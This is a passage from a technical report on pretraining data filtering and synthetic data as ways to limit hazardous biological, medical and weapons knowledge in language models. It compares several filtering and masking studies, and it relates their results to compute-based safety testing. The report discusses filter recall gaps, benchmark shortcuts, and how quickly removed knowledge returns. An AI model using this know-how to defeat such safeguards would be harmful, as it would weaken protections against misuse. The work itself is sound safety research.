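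Models trained only on synthetic rephrased documents or question-answer pairs did no better than models trained on web text, and models trained only on synthetic textbooks did notably worse. When the training budget was large, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone.

A gain of that size would meet a trigger set at a fourfold increase in effective compute, but it is relative to unfiltered web text, which is a weak baseline. A developer that already filters its web text would probably gain less.

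Kang and colleagues measured only loss, so their results don't show how many facts the models learned. Gu and colleagues measured both. They took a model with 410 million weights that had completed most of its pretraining and trained it on up to 32 billion more tokens, a tenth of them from Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people. In some runs they added short lines containing only a person's name, birth date and occupation, while keeping the total share of biographical text at a tenth. When the short lines had 10 percent as many tokens as the original biographies, the model learned 4 times as many facts as it did without them. At 30 percent, it learned 20 times as many.

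At the 30 percent level, each fact appeared only about three times as often as before, but knowledge rose by much more, as one would expect if many facts had been just below the threshold. To protect general performance, the researchers stopped a run if its loss on general text rose by 0.05 nats. At α = 0.15 and R = 1.0, that increase is equivalent to losing 28 percent of effective compute. A model could learn 20 times as many of these facts as it otherwise would and still appear slightly worse than the model it started from.

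There are two reasons why knowledge can change in this way while overall loss does not. First, the data repeats facts in different words. A model that sees one sentence many times can lower its loss by memorizing the wording, but if it sees ten versions, the fact is the main thing they have in common. Second, questions and answers resemble the way users later ask for the information. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier experiments by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who concluded that developers should mix instruction data into pretraining instead of saving all of it for later.

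The other reason is style. Natural text contains typing errors, odd formatting and fragments of other languages, which are less common in the tidy textbook prose that some models are trained on. Kang and colleagues looked for words and symbols that were common in the test text but rare in some of the training sets, and found paragraph breaks and words in Danish and Turkish. These tokens raised the loss, but a model can be bad at predicting them and still know a lot of chemistry.

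The benefit of synthetic text is limited. In Kang and colleagues' tests, the best share of rephrased prose was about 30 percent at every scale. For question-answer pairs, it fell from about 50 percent toward 30 as models and training budgets grew, and for synthetic textbooks it was often below 5 percent in the smaller runs. A high synthetic share hurt larger models more. Using a larger model to generate the text did not always help. Text from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights was more useful than text from one with 3 billion, but text from a model with 70 billion was no better, and for rephrased prose it was worse. These tests measured loss on natural text, so the best share for teaching a model a particular set of facts could be different.

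When the number of training tokens is fixed, adding worked explanations also leaves less room for plain statements of other facts. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* examines this trade-off by showing models every fact in plain form but only some of the facts inside chains of reasoning.

Synthetic text also makes it harder to track what a model has trained on. A rephrased document mostly repeats its source, so a developer can assign it to the same field. The textbooks in Kang and colleagues' study, however, started from outlines based on web text, and the generator filled in the rest from what it had learned in training. A developer who removes virology papers from the web text and then adds such textbooks would have to filter the textbooks too.

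## What removing hazardous text does to language models

Filtering is the reverse of upweighting, and the mixing laws give different predictions of how much it raises the loss in a field. In 2025, three research teams compared models of the same size trained with and without text about biology or weapons. The filtered models performed about as well overall as the unfiltered ones but worse in the target field, though how much worse depends heavily on the test.

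### Filtering biology text from a model with 6.9 billion weights

*Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is the most fully documented of these experiments. It came out in August 2025 and appeared at ICLR 2026. The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on a final 50 billion tokens with more science. All the models had the same design and trained on the same number of tokens.

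The target was published biology that relates to biological weapons but is fairly harmless in itself. The makers of the WMDP-Bio test had already collected 24,453 papers of this kind and 66,360 papers on general biology. The team used them to build a filter with two stages:

1. **A blocklist.** A language model picked out specialist terms from 15,231 of the target papers, then went through the list again and dropped terms with no bearing on biological risk. The team kept a term only if at least 40 percent of its occurrences were in the target papers. That left 6,178 terms, and the filter flags any document that contains two or more of them.
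2. **A classifier.** A small language model, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labeled documents, reads each flagged document and estimates the probability that it contains the target knowledge. The filter removes the document if any part of it scores above about 1 percent.

The "strong" filter used only the blocklist and removed 8.4 percent of documents in pretraining and 9.4 percent in the final phase. The "weak" filter did the same in pretraining, but in the final phase it sent flagged documents to the classifier and removed only 5.0 percent of all documents. The team replaced the removed documents with flagged ones that the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of science about the same. Filtering added less than 1 percent to training compute, even with both the blocklist and the classifier used throughout.

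The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio in two formats. In the first, the model gets four options and picks one. In the second, the team measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the others, adjusts for length, and takes the most probable one. Random guessing scores 25 percent in both. The general tests were MMLU, LAMBADA, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a passage).

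| Pretraining filter | Final-phase filter | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | MMLU | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 76.4% | 55.8% | 47.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist (strong) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 75.7% | 55.9% | 47.3% |
| Blocklist | Both stages (weak) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 76.9% | 55.8% | 54.1% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 78.4% | 55.4% | 51.8% |
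| Both stages | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 77.2% | 55.7% | 48.9% |

The filtered models scored within sampling error of chance when the answer options were hidden, but 9 to 12 points above chance when the options were shown. EleutherAI's summary of *Deep Ignorance* describes the best filters as reducing the score to nearly random, which is accurate only for the hidden format. The four filters are hard to rank because the test with options shown has only 868 questions, which gives each score a sampling error of about 1.6 points, and the differences between filters are not much larger.

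General performance barely changed. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weak filter lowered it by 0.1. The weak filter's 7-point gain on LAMBADA probably has little to do with biology, because scores on that test also rose by 8 to 10 points when the team gave models some extra training on multiple-choice questions. The average of the other three tests is 59.0 percent for the unfiltered model, 58.3 for the strong filter and 59.2 for the weak one. The team also scored high-school and college biology separately, since a crude filter would probably harm those subjects first. The team described the effects on general performance as minor.

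### Shortcuts in the multiple-choice questions

A model can do well on WMDP-Bio without knowing much biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. When *Deep Ignorance* gave three other models the answer options without the questions, they scored between 50 and 55 percent. All three got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right, so *Deep Ignorance* removed those and used the other 868 for the format with options shown. For the format with options hidden, it removed 197 questions that make no sense without the full list, such as those with "all of the above".

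On the full test, the unfiltered model scored 52.8 percent and the weakly filtered one 41.2 percent. These scores alone make the filtered model look considerably more knowledgeable than it was. The filter also lowered the score on the 405 questions with shortcuts, from 73 to 57 percent, which suggests that recognizing a likely answer takes some familiarity with the field.

The 868 questions must still contain some shortcuts, because a question stayed in if any of the three models missed it. Part of the filtered models' 9 to 12 points above chance probably comes from guessing with these shortcuts, and part may come from inference based on the ordinary biology they had learned.

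A failed experiment is further evidence of guesswork. The team mixed documents full of false biology into the final training phase, hoping that wrong beliefs would lower scores further. Instead, the filtered models' scores often rose. False statements should not teach a model correct answers, so the team suspects that the documents made the models more familiar with biological language and better at exploiting patterns in the answer options.

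The team also ruled out the possibility that the filtered models scored low because the filter had removed exam-style text and left them unfamiliar with the format. They trained the unfiltered model and a weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice practice documents. Both gained about 2 points on the hazardous questions, and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points.

The unfiltered model was not very strong. The team trained it only until it passed 50 percent on the full test, whereas Llama 3.1 8B, an open model of similar size with far more training, scores 72 percent. A filter that works for a modest model might work less well for one that learns faster from the same text. Whether the effect changes with scale is a separate question.

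### What "33 percent" is relative to

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic. To remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the researchers used a classifier to score each document for harmfulness and removed every document above a threshold. They trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of examples, with one model in each pair trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data.

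They compared six kinds of classifier by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged documents that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful documents that are flagged). A perfect score is 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written description of harmful content, scored highest at 0.96, but running it over a whole corpus would have cost too much. They chose a much smaller fine-tuned model that scored 0.94.

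These scores come from synthetic documents written by a language model, and they poorly predicted how well filtering worked on real text. When the team used Sonnet to double-check the small classifier's decisions, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model trained with no filter. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that a short description may not capture what counts as harmful.

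Their headline result is that filtering reduced accuracy on hazardous questions by "33% relative". The raw accuracy fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, a drop of 2.9 points. That is about 9 percent of the original accuracy. The 33 percent comes from first subtracting the 25 percent that a model would get by guessing:

share kept = (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 = 0.67

Filtering therefore removed a third of the model's margin over chance, a sensible measure of the loss because random guessing gets a quarter of the questions right. But the margin is only 8.7 points, so small errors in accuracy can noticeably change this fraction. Each accuracy has a reported uncertainty of 0.4 points, and if these are independent standard errors, the true reduction could easily be anywhere from 28 to 39 percent.

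The same calculation makes the two studies easier to compare:

| Model and test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Margin over chance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, WMDP | 33.7% | 30.8% | 33% |
| *Deep Ignorance*, weak filter, full WMDP-Bio | 52.8% | 41.2% | 42% |
| The same, without shortcut questions | 43.0% | 34.0% | 50% |
| The same, options hidden | 36.3% | 26.8% | 84% |

One filter on one model appears to remove between 42 and 84 percent of the measured knowledge, depending on how researchers test for it. The 33 percent reduction measured at Anthropic may therefore understate the effect of Anthropic's filter, if the test used there had as many shortcuts as WMDP-Bio. The lower figure could also reflect a more cautious filter or a model that had little hazardous knowledge to remove.

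Chen and colleagues measured general performance by accuracy on mathematics, MMLU, and MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, and by perplexity on prose and code. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the two perplexity measures are closely related to aggregate loss. None of the five measures showed a significant drop in performance at the threshold that produced the 33 percent figure. A 1 percent rise in perplexity adds about 0.01 nats to the loss. At α = 0.15 and R = 1.0, as in the earlier examples, that would lower effective compute by 6 percent, far less than the fourfold change that triggers testing.

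The 33 percent figure comes from one of a range of thresholds the team tested. Filters that were too aggressive hurt results in chemistry and biology most. Mathematics results were noisy, getting worse at some thresholds and better at others.

### Loss on biology, related fields and general text

Losses, unlike benchmark scores, can be converted directly into effective compute. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured loss separately on the field they removed, on neighboring fields and on everything else in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens. They assigned each article only the topic that Wikipedia's own classifier scored highest. Biology made up 3.7 percent of the tokens.

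A weak filter removed the biology articles. A strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so those given filtered data trained more on the remaining subjects.

Before measuring loss, the researchers fitted a small correction to each model, with one adjustable number per token in the vocabulary. A model trained on text with few biological terms gives those terms very low probabilities in every context, which alone can raise its loss on biology. The correction removes much of this effect, so a high loss after correction is better evidence of missing knowledge.

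They then trained unfiltered models of four sizes, fitted a power law to the loss on each kind of text, and converted each filtered model's loss into compute, much as Rathi and Radford did. In the table, 100 percent is the compute of the full-size unfiltered model. The last column is for a different method, which the next part explains.

| Held-out text | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective gradient masking |
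|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 93% | 33% | 62% |
| Culture, geography, history and society | 110% | 115% | 94–95% |

The smallest unfiltered model used about 2 percent of the largest one's compute, so the biology figures for the two filters fall within the measured range. The 1 percent figure for masking is a slight extrapolation below it.

On general text, the model trained with the weak filter did as well as an unfiltered model trained with 10 percent more compute, because training steps that would have gone to biology went to other subjects. On biology, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a twentieth of the compute. A developer who tested only general text would have ranked the filtered model slightly ahead.

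That mistake does no harm while the filter stays in place, but it becomes dangerous if the developer drops the filter for the next model. On these figures, effective compute would then fall by 9 percent on general text but rise twentyfold on biology, far beyond the 1.5-fold allowance in the earlier examples. The jump for a hazardous specialty could be much smaller, because the models here were tiny and biology made up far more of the data than virology or weapons text would.

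The strict filter's small additional effect on biology was not worth the loss in related fields. Compared with the weak filter, it lowered biology only from 5 to 4 percent of the baseline's compute, but it lowered the related fields from 93 to 33 percent. Even the weak filter lowered those fields by 7 percent, presumably because biology articles help a model learn medicine and chemistry. Shilov and colleagues found similar trends when they repeated the experiment with articles on the military and warfare.

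### Label errors

Every filter removes some harmless documents and misses some harmful ones. On a test set of scientific papers, the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* had 98 percent recall and 58 percent precision. Adding web documents to the test set lowered precision to 44 percent and left recall unchanged.

Precision on the training corpus was probably lower still. The team used a language model to label about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged. It labeled only about 8,500 of them, or 11 percent, as containing the target knowledge. If those documents were typical, the strong filter removed about eight harmless documents for every relevant one, and relevant documents made up about 1 percent of the corpus. That estimate is close to the 0.94 percent of pretraining documents removed by another of the team's filters, which used both stages and raised the classifier's threshold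 from about 1 percent to 50 percent.

Even with the classifier, the weak filter made some obvious mistakes. It removed a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that ended early because of COVID-19, a news story about oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting C# code. Much of what it removed from the scientific papers was ordinary biomedical and public health research.

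The team accepted this because it wanted to miss as little hazardous text as possible, and it expects better classifiers to reduce unnecessary removals. It removed more than 8 percent of the documents with little effect on most benchmarks, and so concluded in its summary of *Deep Ignorance* that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. The conclusion is a fair reading of the benchmark scores, but broad benchmarks would not reveal much about the quality of a model's advice on, for example, hospital infections. The paper acknowledges that removing so much text may affect models in ways that standard tests do not cover.

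Missed documents are the greater worry for safety. If 1 percent of the corpus was relevant, a recall of 98 percent would leave about 80,000 relevant documents among the 410 million used in pretraining. The true number could be higher because the team measured recall largely on scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, and a forum post may discuss the same subject without using two terms from the list.

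Shilov and colleagues tested how much such leftovers matter by training a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish. They filtered out the Spanish stories but deliberately left some unlabeled so that the filter would miss them. The model's loss on Spanish fell quickly once even a few Spanish stories got through. This favors the power-law account of filtering, in which the last traces of a field have a large effect. But a language is an unusual target, since every Spanish story teaches the same common words and grammar. Facts about pathogens are more separate from one another, and Gu and colleagues' results on rare facts suggest that a model may not learn a fact at all if only a few copies of it remain. When the answer options were hidden, the chance-level scores in *Deep Ignorance* were consistent with this.

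Shilov and colleagues' alternative to filtering, selective gradient masking, makes label errors less damaging. It keeps the target text in the training data but tries to confine what the model learns from it to a small set of weights:

1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of each layer for the target field. In the Wikipedia model, this was 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units.
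2. When a document is labeled as biology, training changes only the reserved weights.
3. For a tenth of the other documents, the reserved weights are switched off, so the model learns to work without them. The rest train the whole model as usual.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Although training on an unlabeled biology document can change any weight, it mostly changes the reserved ones, because the model already uses those for biology. In the Spanish experiment, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabeled, and the model trained on it normally. After the researchers deleted the reserved weights, the model's loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on just under a million Spanish tokens. If an ordinary filter had missed the same text, the model would have kept the benefit of all 144 million tokens.

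The method loses about 6 percent of the compute spent on general training, whereas filtering slightly improved general performance. On the Wikipedia data, the method removed more biology knowledge than the strict filter and did less damage to medicine, chemistry and environment, though it damaged those subjects more than the weak filter did. Shilov and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. Their models were too small to score meaningfully on WMDP, so they measured only loss, and a high loss on biology does not prove that a dangerous ability is gone.

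### What filtering leaves in place

Filtering appears to work better on facts than on attitudes. *Deep Ignorance* also examined a model with 1.7 billion weights that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. Compared with its unfiltered counterpart, this model was only slightly harder to retrain to comply with harmful requests, and it was more likely to comply when the prompt contained examples of compliance. The paper hypothesizes that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a willingness to be rude or comply with harmful requests does not depend on any particular text.

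Filtering had a lasting effect when it targeted factual knowledge. Further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers raised the filtered models' scores, but they remained below the unfiltered model's.

But a filtered model can still use information in its prompt. The team wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they had it. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read and reason about a scientific text, which is consistent with the steady general scores.

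Filtered models can still use hazardous information supplied to them, which matters more when they can search the web. *Deep Ignorance* recommends combining filtering with other safeguards. It found that a second technique, which disrupts a model's internal processing when hazardous topics come up, reduced the use of supplied information, but no combination it tested withstood both further training and supplied documents. The paper also describes a possible benefit for models that stay on a developer's servers, since the developer could give trusted biologists a database of sensitive material and withhold it from everyone else.

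The paper also argued, in a footnote, that a model with a search tool would give a malicious user little extra help because the user could run the same search. Kyle O'Brien, one of its two lead authors, no longer finds that convincing. In the fall of 2026, O'Brien worried that the paper had painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering, and wrote that filtering is not enough by itself for models whose weights anyone can download. O'Brien thinks the footnote's argument was based too much on the chatbots of 2025. O'Brien, for example, knows how to code but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run experiments around the clock.

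## Whether the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grows with scale

The filtering experiments don't show how the gap changes as models grow, but two teams trained series of models of increasing size and both found that it widens. Much of the dispute over assessment schedules depends on whether this happens. If a large enough model can make up for missing text by learning from everything else, aggregate loss is a fair guide to its hazardous knowledge whatever the filter removed. If the gap grows with scale, models with the same aggregate loss will differ more and more in the removed field.

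### Medical text and models with up to 1.8 billion weights

Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the forget domain because they could not afford models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Their definition covers clinical information, drugs and human physiology, along with virology and immunology. Biology served as the near neighbor that a good filter should leave alone. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web text, increasing the data in proportion to model size, and compared three kinds of filter:

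- **Document filtering** drops every document that a classifier labels as medical.
- **Loss masking** leaves the text intact, but training ignores the model's predictions on medical tokens. The model still reads those tokens as context for the words that follow.
- **Token removal** also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

Labeling single tokens is harder than labeling documents. The researchers first used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can describe. They labeled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, or if it activated one and was next to a token already labeled medical. They then trained a small classifier to reproduce these labels across the whole corpus with little compute.

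About 77 percent of documents contained at least one medical token, and about half the tokens in documents flagged as medical were not medical. A document filter therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still misses medical passages in other documents. In tests on models with 521 million parameters, token filtering raised the loss on medicine as much as document filtering did, while harming performance on biology less.

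Document filtering and token removal both became more effective with scale. At 1.8 billion weights, the compute slowdown on medicine was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal. The 30-fold figure means that the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million weights, which is well inside the range tested. The 7,000-fold figure is much less certain because the matching unfiltered model would have about 22 million weights, fewer than any model tested. Compute grows only about 900-fold from the smallest model to the largest, so the estimate appears to depend on extending the loss curve below the smallest model. A safer conclusion is that the largest token-filtered model predicted medical text less well than the smallest unfiltered one.

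After some training on multiple-choice questions, the largest filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Their scores on other subjects stayed about the same, except for a slight drop in biology with token filtering. Scores near chance can't fall much further, so these exams are a poor way to distinguish a 30-fold slowdown from a 7,000-fold one.

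Open-ended questions showed the difference between the filters more clearly. Rathi and Radford asked the models common consumer health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. According to the paper's text, token-filtered models' answers were 4 times less coherent and relevant than the baseline's and 10 times less correct, but a chart caption gives these figures as 3 times and up to 20 times, respectively. One answer wrongly described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Document filtering degraded the answers less.

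Filtering was about ten times less effective when it began 40 percent of the way through training than when it ran from the start. In another test, the researchers randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, and even a small increase in errors reduced the slowdown considerably.

A simple classifier could tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well using a filtered model's internal activity as using the unfiltered model's, and this gap did shrink with scale. A large filtered model can apparently recognize that a text is medical while knowing little medicine.

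### Four specialist fields and models with up to 5 billion weights

Roland and colleagues studied much smaller fields. They trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code together equaled 1 percent of the amount of general data. The filtered models were trained on the virology text but not on the other three fields.

The domain compute ratio stayed close to 1 at every model size on general text and on virology. On the removed fields it fell as the models grew, so larger filtered models performed only as well as the baseline had at earlier and earlier points in its training. The evidence is weakest for the two largest sizes, 2 and 5 billion parameters, which had one run each, while each smaller size had three.

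The ratio can fall even as the model's knowledge grows. In a summary of the work, Roland and colleagues caution that bigger filtered models were still better at the removed fields in absolute terms than smaller ones, though they had fallen further behind unfiltered models of their own size.

The team also fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from each removed field, to see how much it would recover. Larger models recovered less. But the sample was the same size for every model, while the amount of specialist text in the baseline's training grew a hundredfold:

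| Model size (weights) | General tokens | Tokens per specialist field | Fine-tuning sample as a share of the field's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.96 billion | 2.4 million | 22% |
| 200 million | 4.0 billion | 10 million | 5% |
| 800 million | 16.1 billion | 40 million | 1.3% |
| 2 billion | 40.3 billion | 101 million | 0.5% |
| 5 billion | 99.4 billion | 249 million | 0.2% |

The smallest model recovered more than a fifth of what it had missed, and the largest recovered a five-hundredth. The test shows that a small, fixed amount of text helps a large model recover a smaller share, but it gives little evidence about how much a model could recover if someone collected more text.

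The gap in the table may widen partly because larger baselines train on more specialist text. That can't be the whole explanation, since Maiwald and colleagues found the same widening in protein models that all trained on the same number of tokens.

### Modules as an alternative to filtering

The study's main purpose was to test a substitute for filtering called gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Like selective gradient masking, the method confines a field's text mostly to weights that the developer can delete later. Each specialist field has its own small block of extra weights in every layer, but the shared weights also learn from some of the specialist text (half the time in the main experiment). During training on general text, the program occasionally switches on a random block so that the model learns to work with or without it. One training run can then produce both a full version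 for vetted virologists and a restricted version for everyone else, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each. At every model size, deleting the blocks had nearly the same effect on the removed fields as filtering.

In a comparison of models with 200 million weights, the ratio on the removed fields was about 0.7 after the researchers deleted the blocks. The model had therefore learned those fields, mostly from other text, about as well as the baseline had after 70 percent of its training.

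The modules did better than filtering when labels were missing. The team trained models with 400 million weights after discarding half of the labels. A filter has to treat unlabeled text as general, so half of the specialist text stayed in the training data, and the filtered models had a ratio of 0.85 on the fields the filter was meant to remove. The models with modules had a ratio of 0.60 on those fields but did slightly worse on general text (0.96 against 0.99). Roland and colleagues attribute the lower ratio to the effect that Shilov and colleagues saw, in which unlabeled text mostly changes the weights that already specialize in its field.

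The figure of 0.85 reflects more than the amount of specialist text. Halfway through its run, the baseline had trained on as much specialist text as the half-filtered model did in total, yet the half-filtered model finished well ahead of the baseline's halfway point. The difference must come from the additional general text and from completing the learning-rate schedule.

### Why the gap widens

Roland and colleagues speculate that a small model improves on virology text mostly by learning how English works, how sentences in papers usually run, and which words tend to occur together. It could learn all of this from other text, so filtering out virology text would have little effect on how well it predicts such text. A larger model would already have learned these patterns, and more of its further improvement would come from facts about particular viruses, which a filtered model can't learn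 because only virology text supplies them. This explanation fits Gu and colleagues' finding that larger models learn rarer facts.

Rathi and Radford describe the same pattern as a difference in scaling exponents. Loss on medical text falls with compute in both series, but with a smaller exponent in the filtered one. If both curves are power laws, the equivalent unfiltered compute is

C_b = K·C_f^ρ, with ρ = α_f ÷ α_b

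where:

- C_f is the filtered model's training compute, and C_b is the compute at which an unfiltered model has the same medical loss.
- α_f and α_b are the exponents of the filtered and unfiltered curves.
- K is a constant.

If ρ were 1, the slowdown would be the same at every scale. If ρ were 0.5, for example, a hundredfold increase in compute would improve the filtered model's performance on medicine only as much as a tenfold increase would improve an unfiltered model's, and the slowdown would become ten times as large.

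Marosi and Antal (2026) test the explanation more directly in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. In their clearest case, they trained models to predict the next move in recorded chess games, but left some or all of the replies to check out of the training loss. The models could still read those replies in the text. They then compared models that were equally good at predicting everything else, which is close to the situation a developer faces with two models of equal aggregate loss.

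Suppose a model trains on a fraction f of the replies to check. The odds that it chooses a legal escape, relative to a model that trained on all of them, are

odds(f) ÷ odds(1) = (f + τ) ÷ (1 + τ)

where τ measures how much the rest of the training data contributes to the skill, in units of what the skill's own examples add. Marosi and Antal found that τ fell from about 0.155 in weak models, with a loss of 2.8 nats on other positions, to about 0.0145 in strong ones, with a loss of 1.85. The formula then gives these relative odds:

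| Replies to check kept in training | Weak model (2.8 nats) | Strong model (1.85 nats) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| None | 0.13 | 0.014 |

As the explanation predicts, the rest of the data accounts for a smaller share of the skill as the model improves. At a given loss, τ showed no trend with model size. This evidence suggests that larger models have a larger gap because they reach a lower loss, and that a small model with the same loss would have the same gap.

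The formula worked well for chess, and also for recall of capital cities in models with 7 billion weights. It was less accurate elsewhere, and its predicted odds for matching brackets in an artificial language were off by a factor of more than five. The formula's exact values are therefore a poor basis for a forecast about virology, though τ fell with progress in every skill tested.

The same experiments give some support to the view that general scale is a good guide. A chess model with 64 million weights that had never trained on replies to check gave nearly half its probability to moves that ignored the check. But when only legal replies were counted, its top choice matched the move played 64 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the fully trained model. It had learned most of what makes a good move from the rest of the game, but not the rule that a player must respond to check.

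### Why school subjects can still converge

A widening gap between filtered and unfiltered models is compatible with the results of Held and colleagues, whose larger models had more similar losses on humanities and science questions. Held and colleagues compared two subjects within each model, while the filtering studies compare filtered and unfiltered models on the same subject.

An invented example shows how both can happen at once:

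| | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology loss, unfiltered | 2.80 | 2.15 |
| Medicine loss, unfiltered | 3.00 | 2.20 |
| Medicine loss, filtered | 3.20 | 2.70 |

The gap on medicine between the filtered and unfiltered models widens from 0.20 to 0.50 nats, while the gap between medicine and biology within the unfiltered model narrows from 0.20 to 0.05 nats.

The experiments also changed different things. Held and colleagues increased compute while keeping each subject's natural share of the text, so longer runs included more humanities text along with more of everything else. Filtering removes the targeted subject's text, so a longer run adds none of it.

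In Marosi and Antal's formula, reducing the supply of text leaves a limited gap, but removing it entirely leaves one that keeps growing. As τ approaches zero, a model that keeps 30 percent of the examples levels off at 0.3 times the full model's odds, while a model that keeps none continues to fall toward zero. The formula explains why a steady supply of text can stop a field from falling ever further behind, but not why school subjects draw closer together. Regional varieties of English with few speakers online suggest that even a steady supply may not be enough if it is very small.

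*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering (2026)* reports that models trained on unfiltered web text do worse than models trained on quality-filtered text when compute is low, but that the gap closes for large, sufficiently trained models. Quality filtering differs from topic filtering because it mostly removes poor examples of things that the remaining text also covers, while a topic filter may remove the only source of a fact.

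Aggregate loss is therefore most reliable as a guide to hazardous knowledge when developers scale up an unchanged mixture. It becomes less reliable with scale when they compare a model trained on a field with one that was not.

### Why the two sets of compute figures are not comparable

A ratio of 0.7 is equivalent to a slowdown of 1.4, which is far smaller than 30 or 7,000. As the earlier comparison showed, the choice of measure explains little of this difference, and the much larger share of medical text in the first corpus explains more.

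The filters also differed in thoroughness. Roland and colleagues assigned labels by source, so removing cybersecurity meant removing a collection of papers while ordinary web pages about computer security stayed in the general data. Rathi and Radford's token filter searched every document for medical content.

The measured gap also depends on which tokens in the test text are counted. Rathi and Radford removed unrelated tokens from their medical test articles before measuring the loss. Roland and colleagues averaged over every token in a paper, including the ordinary English that a filtered model predicts well, which makes the same lack of knowledge look smaller.

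The two studies found trends in the same direction, but because of these differences, their results cannot be combined to estimate the trend's size. A hazardous field such as virology probably makes up a share of the data closer to that of the fields in Roland and colleagues' study than to that of the fields in the other, and a careful developer's filter would probably be more thorough than Roland and colleagues' filter.

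### How quickly a model regains the removed field

As with the models trained on Wikipedia, the gap makes a testing schedule unsafe only when the filtered text returns to the training data. If the gap widens with scale, larger models gain more from restoring that text. In the medical experiment, document filtering had produced a 30-fold gap by 1.8 billion weights, 20 times the 1.5-fold allowance in the earlier examples.

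A model needs much less text to regain a field than to learn it from scratch. Marosi and Antal trained a model with 7 billion weights on a corpus with the programming language Rust cut to 3 percent of its usual share. The model predicted Rust terms with 52 percent accuracy, and 18 percent of its sample programs compiled. An unfiltered model with the same loss on other text reached 76 percent accuracy, and 45 percent of its programs compiled. When training continued on the unfiltered corpus, the filtered model closed half of the accuracy gap with 2.1 percent of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. After further training equal to 13 percent of the full run, 37 percent of the filtered model's programs compiled, compared with 41 percent for the unfiltered model.

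As models improved, they needed less text to catch up on individual skills. In the experiment on capital cities, the models needed 1.1 and 1.8 percent of the text required to learn from scratch when the missing examples were added back at the end of training, but 11 percent or more when they were added back earlier. Rathi and Radford also found that larger filtered models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to catch up on medicine. Whole fields may behave differently, since Marosi and Antal saw no such trend when they removed astronomy, Rust or Chinese from models with 20 to 300 million weights.

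*Deep Ignorance* seems to suggest the opposite, because its filtered models still trailed unfiltered ones after further training on 300 million tokens of relevant papers. But Marosi and Antal note that this was only about 0.055 percent of the pretraining tokens, far less than their Rust model received.

A late training phase could easily supply a few percent of a run's tokens. If a developer filters most of pretraining but uses unfiltered scientific text at the end, the model could learn much of the filtered knowledge in that phase while its aggregate loss hardly changes. The same would apply to a version for trusted biologists, so either change is a reason to test again, regardless of effective compute.

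### The distance to frontier models

Roland and colleagues' largest run used about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and Rathi and Radford's used about 4 × 10^20. The European Union presumes systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP, more than 3,000 times the larger of these.

Some extrapolation from smaller models to larger ones is reasonable. Marosi and Antal used models with 60 million to 1 billion weights to predict how much later a model with 7 billion weights would learn six skills if examples of them were rarer in the training data. They measured the delay by loss on other text, and their predictions were off by an average of only 0.058 nats. But the extrapolation covered a sevenfold increase in model size, and the models in these tests still saw some examples of each skill.

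Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that slip past a filter, or from a handful of examples it finds with a search tool. Experiments with small models would not reveal this reversal, because small models may need many more examples to learn the same thing.

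## Protein models trained without virus data

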